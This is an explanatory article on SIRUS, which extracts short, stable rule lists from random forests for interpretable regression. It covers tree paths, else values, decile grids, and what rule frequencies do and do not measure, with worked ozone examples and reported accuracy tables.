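# Short, Stable Rule Lists from Tree Ensembles for Interpretable Regression, and Why Rule Frequency Matters

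## What is a rule list, and why take one from a tree ensemble?

A rule list is a predictive model made of a few if-then-else statements. Each statement sets one or two conditions on measured quantities and gives one number if the conditions hold and another if they fail. The model combines these numbers into a single prediction. Rule lists are useful when someone must understand a prediction before acting on it. In *SIRUS*, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) give the example of manufacturing aircraft-engine parts. Changing how a factory casts or forges a part has consequences for years, so engineers want to see how the process settings relate to defects, and a forecast alone is of little use to them.

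Researchers have written rule-learning programs since 1969, and much of the later work starts from a tree ensemble, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Ensembles predict well, but one can contain ten thousand rules, far too many to read. SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable RUle Set) extracts a list of about ten. Its first version predicted yes-or-no outcomes, and *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) extended it to regression, the prediction of a number.

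### Regression trees

In regression, an analyst has n cases, each with p inputs, X = (X1, …, Xp), and a numeric response Y. The analyst wants to estimate the regression function m(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average response among cases whose inputs equal x. In one widely used dataset, the cases are days in Los Angeles in 1976, the inputs are weather measurements such as temperature, humidity and visibility, and the response is the day's ozone level.

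A regression tree estimates m by cutting the data into groups and predicting the average of each group. The standard algorithm is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which dates from 1984. All cases start in one group, the root node. A cut consists of a variable j and a value z: cases with Xj below z go to the left, the rest to the right. CART compares cuts by how much they reduce the variance of Y, a criterion that Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, write out in full. In short form it is

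reduction(j, z) = V − (N_L / N) · V_L − (N_R / N) · V_R

where V is the variance of Y among the N cases in the node, and V_L and V_R are the variances among the N_L cases on the left and the N_R cases on the right.

Suppose a node holds four cases with responses 2, 4, 10 and 12. Their variance is 17. A cut that separates 2 and 4 from 10 and 12 leaves a variance of 1 on each side, a reduction of 16. A cut that separates the 2 from the other three reduces the variance by only 8.3. CART tries every available cut, takes the one that reduces variance most, and repeats the search inside each new node until a stopping rule applies. Each terminal node predicts the mean response of its training cases. The search is greedy, meaning that CART never reconsiders an earlier cut.

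### Random forests and boosting

A random forest consists of several hundred trees grown on one dataset, and its prediction is the average of theirs. Averaging identical trees would gain nothing, so Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, used randomness in two ways to make them differ. The algorithm grows each tree on its own bootstrap sample of n cases, drawn at random with replacement from the original n, which leaves out about a third of the cases and repeats some of the others. At every node, it considers only a random subset of the variables, of size mtry, and makes the best cut among those. The R package randomForest grows 500 trees by default and, for regression, sets mtry to p/3, rounded down, where p is the number of variables.

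Breiman also worked out why this helps. If the trees are right on average, the forest's mean squared error is at most the average error of a single tree times the correlation between the residuals of different trees (a residual is the gap between a response and its prediction). On the Boston Housing data, he estimated a tree error of 26.3 and a correlation of 0.45, which gives a product of 11.8. His corresponding estimate of the forest's error was 11.6. A smaller mtry lowers the correlation but makes each tree less accurate, so its value has to balance the two effects.

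Boosting builds the trees of an ensemble one after another. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) describes a least-squares version in which the model begins as the mean of Y. The algorithm computes the residuals, fits a small tree to them, adds a multiple of that tree to the model, and repeats. Each boosted tree therefore depends on all the earlier ones and fits what they missed. The trees of a forest are independent random attempts at the same task. SIRUS counts how many trees contain the same rule, and this count is easier to interpret when the trees are independent.

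### From ten thousand operations to a dozen rules

Every node of a tree corresponds to a rule, since the cuts on the way to it are conditions that a case either meets or fails. Bénard and colleagues illustrate the form with two conditions:

If X1 < 1.12 and X3 ≥ 0.7, then Ŷ = 0.18, else Ŷ = 4.1.

For the Los Angeles data, SIRUS produced eleven rules. One of them gives an ozone level of 20 when the temperature is at least 65°F and visibility is below 150 miles, and 7 otherwise. The first number is the mean response of the training cases that meet both conditions, and the second, called the else value, is the mean of all the other cases. Some authors use "rule list" for an ordered list in which the first matching rule determines the prediction. In SIRUS, all eleven rules contribute to every prediction, which is a weighted sum of their outputs plus a constant.

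Reproducing the prediction of a 500-tree forest by hand means following the case down every tree, with perhaps ten or twenty comparisons in each, and then averaging the results. Bénard and colleagues estimate the total at about 10,000 operations. A list of twelve rules takes twelve checks of one or two conditions each, twelve multiplications and a sum.

How much accuracy a rule list loses varies. Accuracy is usually measured by the unexplained variance, which is the mean squared prediction error divided by the variance of Y. A value of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. Bénard and colleagues estimated it by ten-fold cross-validation, testing on each tenth of the data in turn after fitting the model on the other nine tenths. On data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten inputs used to predict a measure of disease progression over one year, twelve rules left 0.56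 of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.55 for a random forest and 0.67 for a single CART tree.

That is a favourable case, because even the forest explained less than half of the variance, so a short list could not lose much accuracy. On the Housing data, the forest had an error of 0.13, while SIRUS with six rules had an error of 0.30, slightly worse than the single tree's 0.28.

### Why a single tree is not enough

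A reader who wants an intelligible model might reasonably ask for a single tree. In an essay on the two cultures of statistical modelling, Breiman (2001) gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He recalled showing Colorado judges a large tree from a study of delays in criminal cases. One of the cuts singled out a district with longer delays. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people in that district were dragging their feet.

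The anecdote shows how readily people draw conclusions from a single cut. Such conclusions call for caution because, as the same essay reports, Breiman could remove a random 2 to 3 percent of the training data and get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. If the Colorado tree was similarly unstable, removing a handful of cases might have eliminated its cut on the district.

The greedy search explains much of this instability. Several cuts at the root often reduce the variance by nearly the same amount, especially when two variables carry similar information, and dropping a few cases can reverse their order. Later cuts only subdivide the groups that the root cut created, so a change at the root can alter the whole tree below it. Breiman linked the problem to the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after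 the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For example, there are about 140,000 linear regressions that use five of thirty predictors, and many of them usually come within one percent of the best fit.

Recent experiments support his view. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) compares ordinary decision trees with single trees built to represent a whole forest. Over repeated cross-validation, the representative trees used practically the same variables each time. The ordinary trees always used the two variables that were most frequent in the forest and never the two least frequent, but their choice among the rest varied considerably. The two kinds of tree gave about equally stable predictions, so an analyst who checked only the predictions would have missed this difference.

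Averaging many models is a common response to such instability, but it does not always help. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, studied classifiers that assign causes of death from interviews with relatives. They measured how much the predicted classes changed when they refitted a classifier on slightly altered data. Averaging models fitted to random subsamples could make an unstable classifier much more stable, but it could make an already stable one less so, because using a finite number of random subsamples adds some noise that shrinks only slowly as the number grows.

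Averaging therefore helps most where a single tree is least stable, and a random forest uses it to stabilise predictions. But the averaged model loses the readable structure of a single tree. SIRUS also pools many randomised trees, but it selects the nodes that recur often across them.

### Three minimum requirements

Interpretability has no agreed definition. Bénard and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still described the formal conditions for an interpretable model as an open question. Bénard and colleagues instead set three minimum requirements: simplicity, stability and predictivity. A model that fails any of them does not qualify as interpretable, but meeting all three does not guarantee that a particular reader will understand the model.

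A model is simpler when it takes fewer operations to make a prediction, so the number of rules is a natural measure of a rule list's simplicity. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, explain the related idea of simulatability as a person's ability to reproduce every step of the computation within a reasonable time. A person can do this with a dozen rules but not with a forest.

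The predictivity requirement excludes models that are simple and stable but useless. The classification paper on SIRUS gives the example of a model that always predicts the mean. An interpretable model that predicts much worse than a good black box has missed patterns in the data, so its description of the data will be misleading. The Housing result above is therefore a problem for SIRUS, since the forest found much that the six rules did not capture.

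A model is stable if small changes to the data leave its content roughly the same. For rule lists, Bénard and colleagues measure stability by the share of rules that two fits have in common. The argument for including it comes from *Stability* (Yu, 2013), which holds that reliable interpretation needs stability. In her brain-imaging example, Yu and her collaborators modelled how small regions of the visual cortex respond to film clips, to learn which image features drove each region. The experimenter decides whether a volunteer spends two hours in the scanner or ten minutes more or less, and a scientific conclusion should not depend on that choice. The same features should therefore still be selected if a small part of the data is removed.

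Yu's results also suggest that a model can be made more stable with little loss of accuracy. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, is usually tuned only for predictive error. Tuned this way, it selected 58.8 features per region on average. It selected 24.3 when the tuning also accounted for how much the estimates varied between subsamples, and the average correlation between predicted and measured signals fell only from 0.506 to 0.499.

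*Interpretable machine learning* (2019), a survey that Yu co-wrote, advises against interpreting the parts of a model that change under reasonable perturbations. It calls stability a prerequisite for trustworthy interpretations. This partly supports the objection that stability could be seen as a matter of trust that has little to do with understanding, since a reader can follow an unstable tree. Stability also matters to practitioners such as insurers, who refit their pricing models regularly. Côté and Côté warn that experts may come to distrust a model whose structure changes with each update, or reject it outright.

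An analyst also cannot infer stability from good predictions. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, ran a large study of popular interpretation methods on tabular data and found no association between a model's accuracy and the stability of its interpretation, so stability has to be measured separately. Even when a method returns the same list every time, a quite different list may predict just as well (the Rashomon effect), so stability does not show that the list is the only good one.

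SIRUS aims to meet the three requirements in four steps. It first grows a random forest whose trees can split each variable only at a few fixed points. It then selects the rules that occur in more than a chosen share of the trees, whereas the earlier methods RuleFit and Node harvest choose rules by predictive fit. Next, it removes any rule that is a linear combination of more frequent ones. Finally, it weights the remaining rules by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, and allows no negative weights.

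## How is a rule read off a tree node?

SIRUS extracts its rules from small trees. By default, each tree stops after two levels of cuts, according to *Fit SIRUS*, the software's manual page in R Documentation. Such a tree has seven nodes: the root, its two children and their four children. The root holds every case and imposes no condition, so it gives no rule, while each of the other six nodes gives one.

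Suppose a tree predicts a day's ozone level from temperature (variable 1), humidity (variable 2) and visibility (variable 3), using 100 days of invented data. SIRUS allows cuts only at each variable's deciles, the nine values that divide the cases into ten groups of about equal size. The tree first cuts temperature at its sixth decile, 65°F, which puts 60 cool days on the left and 40 warm days on the right. It then cuts the cool days at the fifth decile of humidity, 64 percent, and the warm days at the seventh decile of visibility, 150 miles.

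### Writing a node as a path

Bénard and colleagues describe the way from the root to a node by a path, a set of triplets with one triplet per cut:

P = {(j₁, r₁, s₁), …, (j_d, r_d, s_d)}

Here j is the variable's number, r is the decile's index, and s is L if the node lies to the left of the cut (values below it) or R if it lies to the right (values at or above it). d is the number of cuts on the way to the node. In the example, the node for warm days has the path {(1, 6, R)}, and the node for warm days with low visibility has the path {(1, 6, R), (3, 7, L)}. In the paper's Titanic passenger data, the fare is the sixth variable and its fourth decile is £10.50, so {(6, 4, L)} means a fare below £10.50.

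Because a path is a set, the order of the cuts does not matter. A tree that cuts visibility first and temperature second can contain a node with the same path as a tree that cuts them in the reverse order, and SIRUS counts the two as one. Different paths can also describe the same cases. For example, "temperature below its eighth decile and below its sixth" selects the same days as "temperature below its sixth decile". A later filter in SIRUS handles such duplicates.

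Rules come from a tree's internal nodes as well as its leaves, even though the tree uses only its leaves for prediction. In a tree with two full levels, every leaf has two conditions, so the rules with one condition come from the internal nodes. Eight of the eleven rules in the Los Angeles ozone list have a single condition, so taking rules only from the leaves would have missed most of the list.

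Other methods treat internal nodes in the same way. RuleFit, introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), takes a rule from every node except the root, so a tree with t leaves gives 2(t − 1) rules, or six for a tree with four leaves. Node harvest does the same, according to *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of twelve methods.

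Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, use internal nodes to shorten deep rules. Their method can stop at an early node and ignore the cuts below it, but once it selects a node, it cannot also select a descendant of that node in the same tree. SIRUS has no such restriction, and its ozone list contains both "temperature below 65" and "temperature below 65 and inversion base temperature below 120".

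### From a path to a box and two numbers

Each triplet confines one variable to one side of a cut. A case belongs to the node if it meets all the conditions, so a path defines a region of the input space:

H(P) = all x with x_j < q(j, r) for each triplet (j, r, L), and x_j ≥ q(j, r) for each triplet (j, r, R)

where q(j, r) is the r-th decile of variable j. For the path {(1, 6, R), (3, 7, L)}, the region contains every possible day with a temperature of at least 65°F and visibility below 150 miles, whatever the humidity. Geometrically it is a box, with some sides open to infinity and no limits at all on the variables that the path leaves out.

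The rule returns the mean response of the training cases inside the box or, as its else value, the mean of those outside. With invented ozone levels, the six nodes give these rules:

| Node | Path | Days inside | Mean ozone inside | Mean ozone outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | {(1, 6, L)} | 60 | 8.5 | 22.5 |
| Warm | {(1, 6, R)} | 40 | 22.5 | 8.5 |
| Cool and dry | {(1, 6, L), (2, 5, L)} | 30 | 5 | 18 |
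| Cool and humid | {(1, 6, L), (2, 5, R)} | 30 | 12 | 15 |
| Warm and hazy | {(1, 6, R), (3, 7, L)} | 30 | 26 | 9 |
| Warm and clear | {(1, 6, R), (3, 7, R)} | 10 | 12 | 14.3 |

SIRUS computes both means on the whole training set, although each tree is grown on its own bootstrap sample. A rule therefore depends only on its path and the training data, so every tree that contains the same path yields the same rule with the same two means. In an ordinary forest, two trees with identical cuts would usually predict slightly different values, because each averages over its own sample.

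The outside mean of a rule with two conditions combines several groups. In the row for cool, dry days, the outside mean of 18 averages 30 cool, humid days at 12, 30 warm, hazy days at 26 and 10 warm, clear days at 12. No kind of day in the example has a typical level of 18, so the number is a baseline for comparison with the 5, not a forecast for the "opposite" sort of day. The outside mean describes one coherent group, the other side of the cut, only when the rule has a single condition.

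The two means in a printed rule, weighted by the number of cases behind each, must average to the overall mean, so a reader can also check the rule. Bénard and colleagues ran the classification version on 1,567 semiconductor items, of which 6.6 percent had failed a test. One rule gives a failure rate of 4.15 percent for the 1,253 items with a sensor reading below 5.51 and 16.6 percent for the other 314. The weighted average of these two rates is 6.6 percent.

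### Why the else value stays

Most related methods don't use the outside mean. Friedman and Popescu's rules equal 1 inside the box and 0 outside. *Node harvest* (Meinshausen, 2009) gives each node only the mean of the cases inside it and predicts with a weighted average of these means over the nodes that contain the new case. Liu and colleagues' rules return the mean inside the box and zero outside.

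Bénard and colleagues give two reasons for the else value, and the main one concerns the two children of the root. In the table, the rows for cool days and warm days contain the same rule written in two ways: both return 8.5 for a cool day and 22.5 for a warm one. This holds for any first cut. If L and R are the two children, with mean responses Ȳ_L and Ȳ_R, then

g_L(x) = g_R(x) = Ȳ_L if x is in L, and Ȳ_R if x is in R.

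SIRUS can delete either copy without changing anything, and it always keeps the one with the "<" sign.

Without else values, a rule would contribute the difference between its inside and outside means when a case meets its conditions and nothing otherwise. The rule for cool days would be −14 on cool days and 0 on warm ones, and the rule for warm days would be 14 on warm days and 0 on cool ones. The first minus the second equals −14 on every day, so a regression with an intercept could move weight from one rule to the other and correct the intercept without changing any prediction. Ordinary least squares would have no unique solution, so one of the rules would have to be removed. Bénard and colleagues argue that removing one at random would badly hurt stability, because two fits to similar data could keep different rules from the same cut.

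This argument is weaker than it looks, since a fixed convention such as "always keep the left child" would avoid the random choice in either format. What the else value adds is that the convention needs no justification: the deleted rule is identical to the one that remains, so nobody can object that the wrong one survived. (The four rules with two conditions also depend linearly on the others, and the else value does not remove that redundancy.)

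The choice of format has no effect on the predictions. Write a for a rule's inside mean and b for its outside mean. The rule's output is b, plus (a − b) when the case lies in the box. If β₀ is the intercept of the final model and β_P the weight of the rule with path P, then

β₀ + Σ β_P g_P(x) = (β₀ + Σ β_P b_P) + Σ β_P (a_P − b_P) · 1[x in H(P)]

where 1[x in H(P)] is 1 if x lies in the box and 0 if not. The left side is the model with else values, and the right side is the model without them. The weights are the same, and only the intercept differs.

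For example, suppose a model has an intercept of 1 and weights of 0.4 on the rule for cool days and 0.5 on the rule for warm, hazy days. For a warm, hazy day, the version with else values gives 1 + 0.4 × 22.5 + 0.5 × 26 = 23. Without else values, the intercept becomes 1 + 0.4 × 22.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 14.5. The day satisfies only the second rule, which adds 0.5 × 17 = 8.5, so the total is again 23.

The else value also lets people read each rule on its own. "If the temperature is below 65, ozone is 7, else 19" gives the reader two values to compare, whereas with "If the temperature is below 65, subtract 12" the reader has to look elsewhere for the number to subtract from.

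### Why the cuts lie on a grid

An ordinary regression tree can cut a variable anywhere between two neighbouring observations. SIRUS instead computes each variable's deciles once, on the whole dataset, before growing any tree, and every split in every tree must use one of them. Smaller nodes use the same nine values, except those that would leave one side empty.

SIRUS selects rules by counting the trees that contain the same path. Suppose that ozone rises with temperature and the best cut is near 65°F. Each tree grows on its own bootstrap sample, so the best cut shifts a little from tree to tree. If trees could cut anywhere, one might split at 64.7, another at 65.1 and another at 65.3. Hardly any days fall between these values, so a reader would call them one rule, but they would be counted as three different paths.

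The ozone list shows how much this could matter. The rule that cuts temperature at 65 occurs in 29 percent of the trees, and the least frequent rule on the list occurs in 3.9 percent. If free cuts spread the 29 percent evenly over ten nearby values, each would occur in only 2.9 percent of the trees, and the strongest pattern in the data would fall below the weakest rule on the list. With the grid, the three trees in the example would all cut at the sixth decile. (The published list rounds this value to 65. A Python port of the software by Bénard and colleagues gives the exact decile as 65.4.)

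The bootstrap is only one cause of the shifting. *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees* (Banerjee and McKeague, 2007) studies how precisely data determine the best single cut. When the true relationship is a smooth curve, the error of the estimated cut shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the usual square-root rate. The error shrinks this slowly because cuts near the best one fit almost equally well.

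In a real example from the Everglades, ecologists had 340 measurements of a wetland plant's density at different phosphorus levels. The best cut was at 12.8 parts per billion of phosphorus. The 95 percent confidence interval for the cut was 8.5 to 17.1 by one method and 7.1 to 26.1 by another.

In a simulation with an input spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an S-shaped response, one of the better-performing intervals for the cut had an average length of 0.198 with 200 cases and 0.074 with 2,000. The deciles of such an input are 0.1 apart. With a few hundred cases in this simulation, the cut's location was therefore uncertain by more than one step of the decile grid, and the data did not support a finer grid. Less noisy data would justify finer cuts.

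Bénard and colleagues also formalize the argument. The frequency of a path estimates the probability that a random tree contains it. If an input is continuous and cuts can fall anywhere, there are infinitely many possible cuts, and each has probability zero. An analyst can still count paths in one forest, because a finite dataset allows only finitely many cuts. But a second, independent sample would produce different cuts, and the two rule lists would almost surely have nothing in common. This holds for every method that reads rules off trees with unrestricted cuts. Real measurements are rounded, so exact matches do occur, but too haphazardly to use for selecting rules.

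The grid makes the set of possible paths finite and fixed in advance. The ozone data have nine variables with nine possible cut points each, so there are only 81 possible first cuts, and thousands of trees must often make the same one.

Paths also record the index of a decile, not its value. If the sixth decile of temperature were 64.9 in a new sample instead of 65.4, the path would be the same. Two lists that share a rule by this definition may therefore have slightly different thresholds for it. This is reasonable, since nobody would act differently on 64.9 and 65.4, but part of the method's stability comes from this tolerant definition of "the same rule".

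SIRUS can still treat similar splits as separate rules, even though it limits cuts to a grid of deciles. The ozone list has one rule that cuts temperature at 65 and another, found in 4 percent of the trees, that cuts it at 70. The two rules differ because some trees split at a different decile.

By default, the software applies no grid to a numeric variable with fewer than ten distinct values. A categorical variable needs no grid either. The software puts its categories in order, as tree programs commonly do by mean response, and then splits between them, giving rules such as "first or second class" for the Titanic passengers. According to the R documentation, SIRUS is likely to produce irrelevant rules from variables with many categories, so users should drop or transform them.

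### What the grid costs in accuracy

Restricting the cuts could make the forest less accurate, before SIRUS selects any rules. Bénard and colleagues tested this on eight regression datasets by comparing an ordinary random forest with one limited to decile cuts. The table gives the share of variance each forest left unexplained in ten-fold cross-validation.

| Dataset | Free cuts | Decile cuts |
|---|---|---|
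| Ozone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mpg | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Prostate | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Housing | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Diabetes | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Machine | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Abalone | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Bones | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The authors conclude that accuracy hardly falls except on one dataset, which is a generous reading. On five of the eight datasets, the difference is at most 0.01, no more than the variation between repetitions of the cross-validation. On Machine, however, the error nearly doubles. The increases of 0.03 on Housing and 0.05 on Abalone are also real, since the standard deviations over repetitions are 0.006 or less on both.

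The Machine data describe the processing speed of 209 computers, and the fastest ones are a likely explanation. The grid's highest cut leaves about a tenth of the computers above it, roughly 21. If a few of those are far faster than the rest, no single cut can isolate them, and squared error penalises large misses heavily.

This also helps show where the finished rule list loses accuracy. On Machine, SIRUS with nine rules leaves 0.29 of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary forest. The grid alone accounts for 0.11 of that 0.16 gap, so most of the loss occurs before the method shortens anything. On Housing, SIRUS has an error of 0.30, which is 0.17 higher than the forest's. The grid accounts for only 0.03 of that gap, and the other 0.14 comes from reducing the forest to six rules.

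For classification, Bénard and colleagues tested grids that divide each variable into q groups, with q equal to 2, 5, 10 or 20. They compared the resulting forests with an ordinary forest on eleven datasets, measuring error by 1 − AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so an error of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

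With q = 2, trees can cut only at the median, and the error is often much higher than with free cuts. It rises from 0.01 to 0.14 on a spam-detection dataset and from 0.23 to 0.32 on one about liver disorders. These two errors fall to 0.03 and 0.27 with q = 5, and to 0.02 and 0.25 with q = 10, where no dataset is more than about 0.02 worse than with free cuts. Doubling q to 20 improves no dataset by more than 0.02, so 10 is a sensible default for these data. The largest relative loss is still considerable, since the error on the Wilt dataset is 0.02 with deciles and 0.007 without.

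The grid seems to do less harm in classification than in regression, perhaps partly because classification is measured by AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks the cases. A forest that cannot reach the most extreme values may still rank the cases correctly.

Bénard and colleagues say the losses are small because a grid still allows many boxes. Ten variables with ten groups each give 10¹⁰ cells, so a forest can still find local patterns. That reasoning applies when several variables act together, but not when the response changes sharply at a point within one group of a single variable, because no combination of other cuts can reproduce the missing one. An analyst who expects such a threshold can raise q, and setting q equal to the number of cases restores the ordinary forest, but the trees then scatter one pattern over many paths again.

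## What does a rule's frequency tell us?

SIRUS chooses among its thousands of candidate rules by counting. A rule's frequency is the share of the forest's trees that contain its path:

frequency of P = (number of trees that contain P) / M

where M is the number of trees. If 450 of 9,000 trees contain a path, its frequency is 0.05. SIRUS keeps the rules whose frequency exceeds a threshold, p0. For the Los Angeles ozone data, a forest of about 9,000 trees gave Bénard and colleagues this list:

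| Rule | Frequency | Ozone if true | Ozone if false | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature < 65 | 0.29 | 7 | 19 | 0.12 |
| Inversion base temperature < 189 | 0.17 | 7 | 18 | 0.07 |
| Temperature ≥ 65 and visibility < 150 | 0.063 | 20 | 7 | 0.31 |
| 500-millibar height < 5840 | 0.061 | 10 | 20 | 0.072 |
| Inversion base height < 2110 | 0.060 | 16 | 7 | 0.14 |
| Inversion base height < 2960 | 0.058 | 15 | 6 | 0.10 |
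| Temperature ≥ 65 and inversion base height < 2110 | 0.051 | 21 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Visibility < 150 | 0.048 | 14 | 7 | 0.18 |
| Temperature < 65 and inversion base temperature < 120 | 0.043 | 5 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Temperature < 70 | 0.040 | 8 | 20 | 0.14 |
| Inversion base temperature < 227 | 0.039 | 9 | 22 | 0.21 |

The weights come from a later step, the regression that combines the rules.

The frequency of a path P in the forest estimates p_n(P), the probability that a randomly grown tree contains P when the 330 days of ozone data are held fixed. Given the data, the trees are independent, so the frequency equals p_n(P) on average and approaches it as more trees are added. This probability depends on the dataset and on how the trees are grown, so a new dataset would have its own.

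### Why a frequent path should mark a strong pattern

Bénard and colleagues treat a high frequency as the sign of a strong and robust pattern because of the two kinds of randomness in a forest. If a cut was only narrowly the best in the full data, another cut will beat it in many bootstrap samples. The random subsets of variables also change which cuts are available from tree to tree. A path that appears in many trees was therefore the best choice in many versions of the data and against many sets of alternatives.

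The argument is reasonable, but bootstrap sampling is a mild test because each case is missing from only about 37 percent of the samples. A cut that owed its advantage entirely to one extreme case could still appear in up to 63 percent of the trees that consider its variable. If the advantage required three cases to be present, the figure would be about 25 percent. A high frequency is therefore better evidence against a near tie between cuts than against dependence on a few influential cases.

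Counting how often rules appear also favours short ones. A two-condition rule recurs only if many trees share two cuts, rather than the one that a one-condition rule needs. Either cut can be at the root, so the two-condition rule's probability is the sum over both orders, but it is usually still far less frequent.

### Too few trees, or an unusual sample

A frequency can mislead because the forest has too few trees, or because the data happen to be unusual. Bénard and colleagues split its variance accordingly:

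variance of the frequency = p̄(1 − p̄)/M + (1 − 1/M) · V

Here p̄ and V are the mean and variance of p_n(P) over all the datasets the analyst might have collected. The term with p̄ is the Monte Carlo error, which comes from using a finite number of trees and shrinks towards zero as M grows. V is the sampling error, which adding trees does not reduce.

Suppose a rule's true frequency, the value an infinitely large forest grown on the same data would give, is 0.050, and SIRUS keeps rules with frequencies above 0.045. With 500 trees, the standard error of the estimated frequency is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about 0.0097. The threshold is only half a standard error below the true frequency, so SIRUS wrongly drops the rule in about 30 percent of forests. With 9,000 trees, the standard error is 0.0023, and SIRUS drops the rule about 1.5 percent of the time. Two analysts running SIRUS on the same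 data would get different results for this rule 42 percent of the time with 500 trees and 3 percent of the time with 9,000.

If the data also vary, so that p_n(P) has a standard deviation of 0.010 from one sample to the next, the total error is 0.0140 with 500 trees, 0.0103 with 9,000 and 0.0100 with a million. Beyond a few thousand trees, almost all the error comes from the sample.

Two runs on the same data can share many more rules than runs on different samples. On a dataset about liver disorders, Bénard and colleagues found that reruns on the same data shared 95 percent of their rules, while fits to different cross-validation folds shared 58 percent.

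The standard error also limits how precisely we can rank the rules in a published list. A frequency of 0.06 estimated from 9,000 trees has a standard error of 0.0025, so the order of the ozone rules at 0.063, 0.061, 0.060 and 0.058 could easily change in a rerun.

### When SIRUS stops growing trees

SIRUS removes most of the Monte Carlo error by growing trees until two runs on the same data would share 95 percent of their rules on average. It estimates this agreement from a single forest. For each path, let F(P) be the probability that a new forest of M trees would contain the path in too few trees to pass the threshold. This is a binomial probability that follows from the path's observed frequency. The expected disagreement is

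ε = Σ F(P) · (1 − F(P)) / Σ (1 − F(P))

where both sums run over all paths. The product F(P) · (1 − F(P)) is the probability that one run keeps the path and the other drops it, so the top line is the number of rules on one list that one would expect to be missing from the other. The bottom line is the expected length of a list. The forest stops growing when ε falls below 0.05.

In the example above, F is 0.30 with 500 trees, and the product is 0.21. On a list of about ten rules, this one rule would add 0.021 to ε, more than two fifths of the allowance. With 9,000 trees it would add 0.0015. A rule with a frequency of 0.29 adds practically nothing with either number of trees, because no forest of these sizes would place it below the threshold. The number of trees needed therefore depends on how many rules lie close to the threshold. The standard error falls with the square root of M, so a rule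 one fifth as far from the threshold requires 25 times as many trees.

The best threshold is unknown while the trees are growing, so the software averages ε over many thresholds, each halfway between two neighbouring values among the 50 highest frequencies. This approximation seems harmless because, on a German credit dataset, the estimated agreement stayed between 0.90 and 1 for all thresholds, and the extremes occurred only for very short lists.

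Bénard and colleagues tested the stopping rule on nine classification datasets. It stopped the forest's growth at between 4,220 and 20,650 trees. When they then ran SIRUS twice on each dataset, the average agreement between runs was 0.941 to 0.955, close to the target. SIRUS typically needs about ten times as many trees as an ordinary forest, whose accuracy levels off at around 500. But SIRUS trees have only two levels, so the total computing time is similar. Growing the forest further would not improve the predictions, because SIRUS uses the forest only to choose the paths.

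### What a frequency does not measure

A frequency of 0.29 means that a rule appears in 29 percent of the trees, not that it has a 29 percent chance of being true. Every tree has to make a first cut, whether or not the data contain a pattern, so the frequencies of all possible first cuts add up to 1. The ozone data allow 81 first cuts, so their average frequency would be 0.012 even if the response were pure noise, and chance patterns in the sample would lift some of them well above that. In the real data, the eight one-condition rules on the list account for 77 percent of all first cuts, far more than the 10 percent that eight average cuts would have. This comparison with noise is strong evidence of a pattern, which the 0.29 would not be on its own.

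Under idealised conditions, frequency identifies real structure. In *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests*, Behr, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied a response that is a sum of terms, each of which switches on when certain variables are all above or below fixed cut points. They measured how often a set of variables, each with a direction (high or low), appears together in the trees, weighting each path according to its depth. With enough data, this measure reaches its maximum only for sets that make up one or more of the true terms. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent and that no variable belongs to two terms. It covers only variables and directions, so it does not show that the cut points in a frequent rule are correct.

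A rule's frequency also doesn't measure the size of its effect. In the ozone list, "temperature below 65" separates days with a mean ozone level of 7 from days with a mean of 19, a gap of 12. "Temperature below 70" has the same gap, 8 against 20, but its frequency is one seventh as high. The rule at the bottom of the list has a larger gap than either. The count depends on whether a cut is the best one available in a tree, not on how much better it is than the alternatives. Similarly, in the result by Behr and colleagues, the maximum of their measure depends only on the number of variables in the set, so weak and strong interactions both reach it.

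A more frequent rule does not necessarily have a larger weight. The rule for warm days with low visibility has the largest weight, 0.31, although the top rule is more than four times as frequent. The least frequent rule has the second-largest weight.

### How the number of candidate variables limits frequency

A one-condition rule comes from a tree's root, so a tree can contain it only if the random subset of variables considered at the root includes the rule's variable. The chance of this is mtry/p, where mtry is the size of the subset and p is the total number of variables. Bénard and colleagues keep the usual mtry of p/3, with a minimum of 2. The ozone data have nine variables, so mtry is 3 and no one-condition rule can have a frequency above 1/3.

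A frequency of 0.29 is therefore close to the maximum. The frequencies of the two rules that cut temperature, at 65 and at 70, add up to 0.33, so apparently nearly every tree that could cut on temperature at the root did so.

The inversion base temperature comes next, and the frequencies of its two rules add up to 0.21. It is a candidate for the root split without temperature in 3/9 × 6/8, or 25 percent, of trees, and the root apparently splits on it in most of those. Its frequency is lower mainly because it ranks behind temperature, so the frequency doesn't show whether it is slightly or much less informative than temperature.

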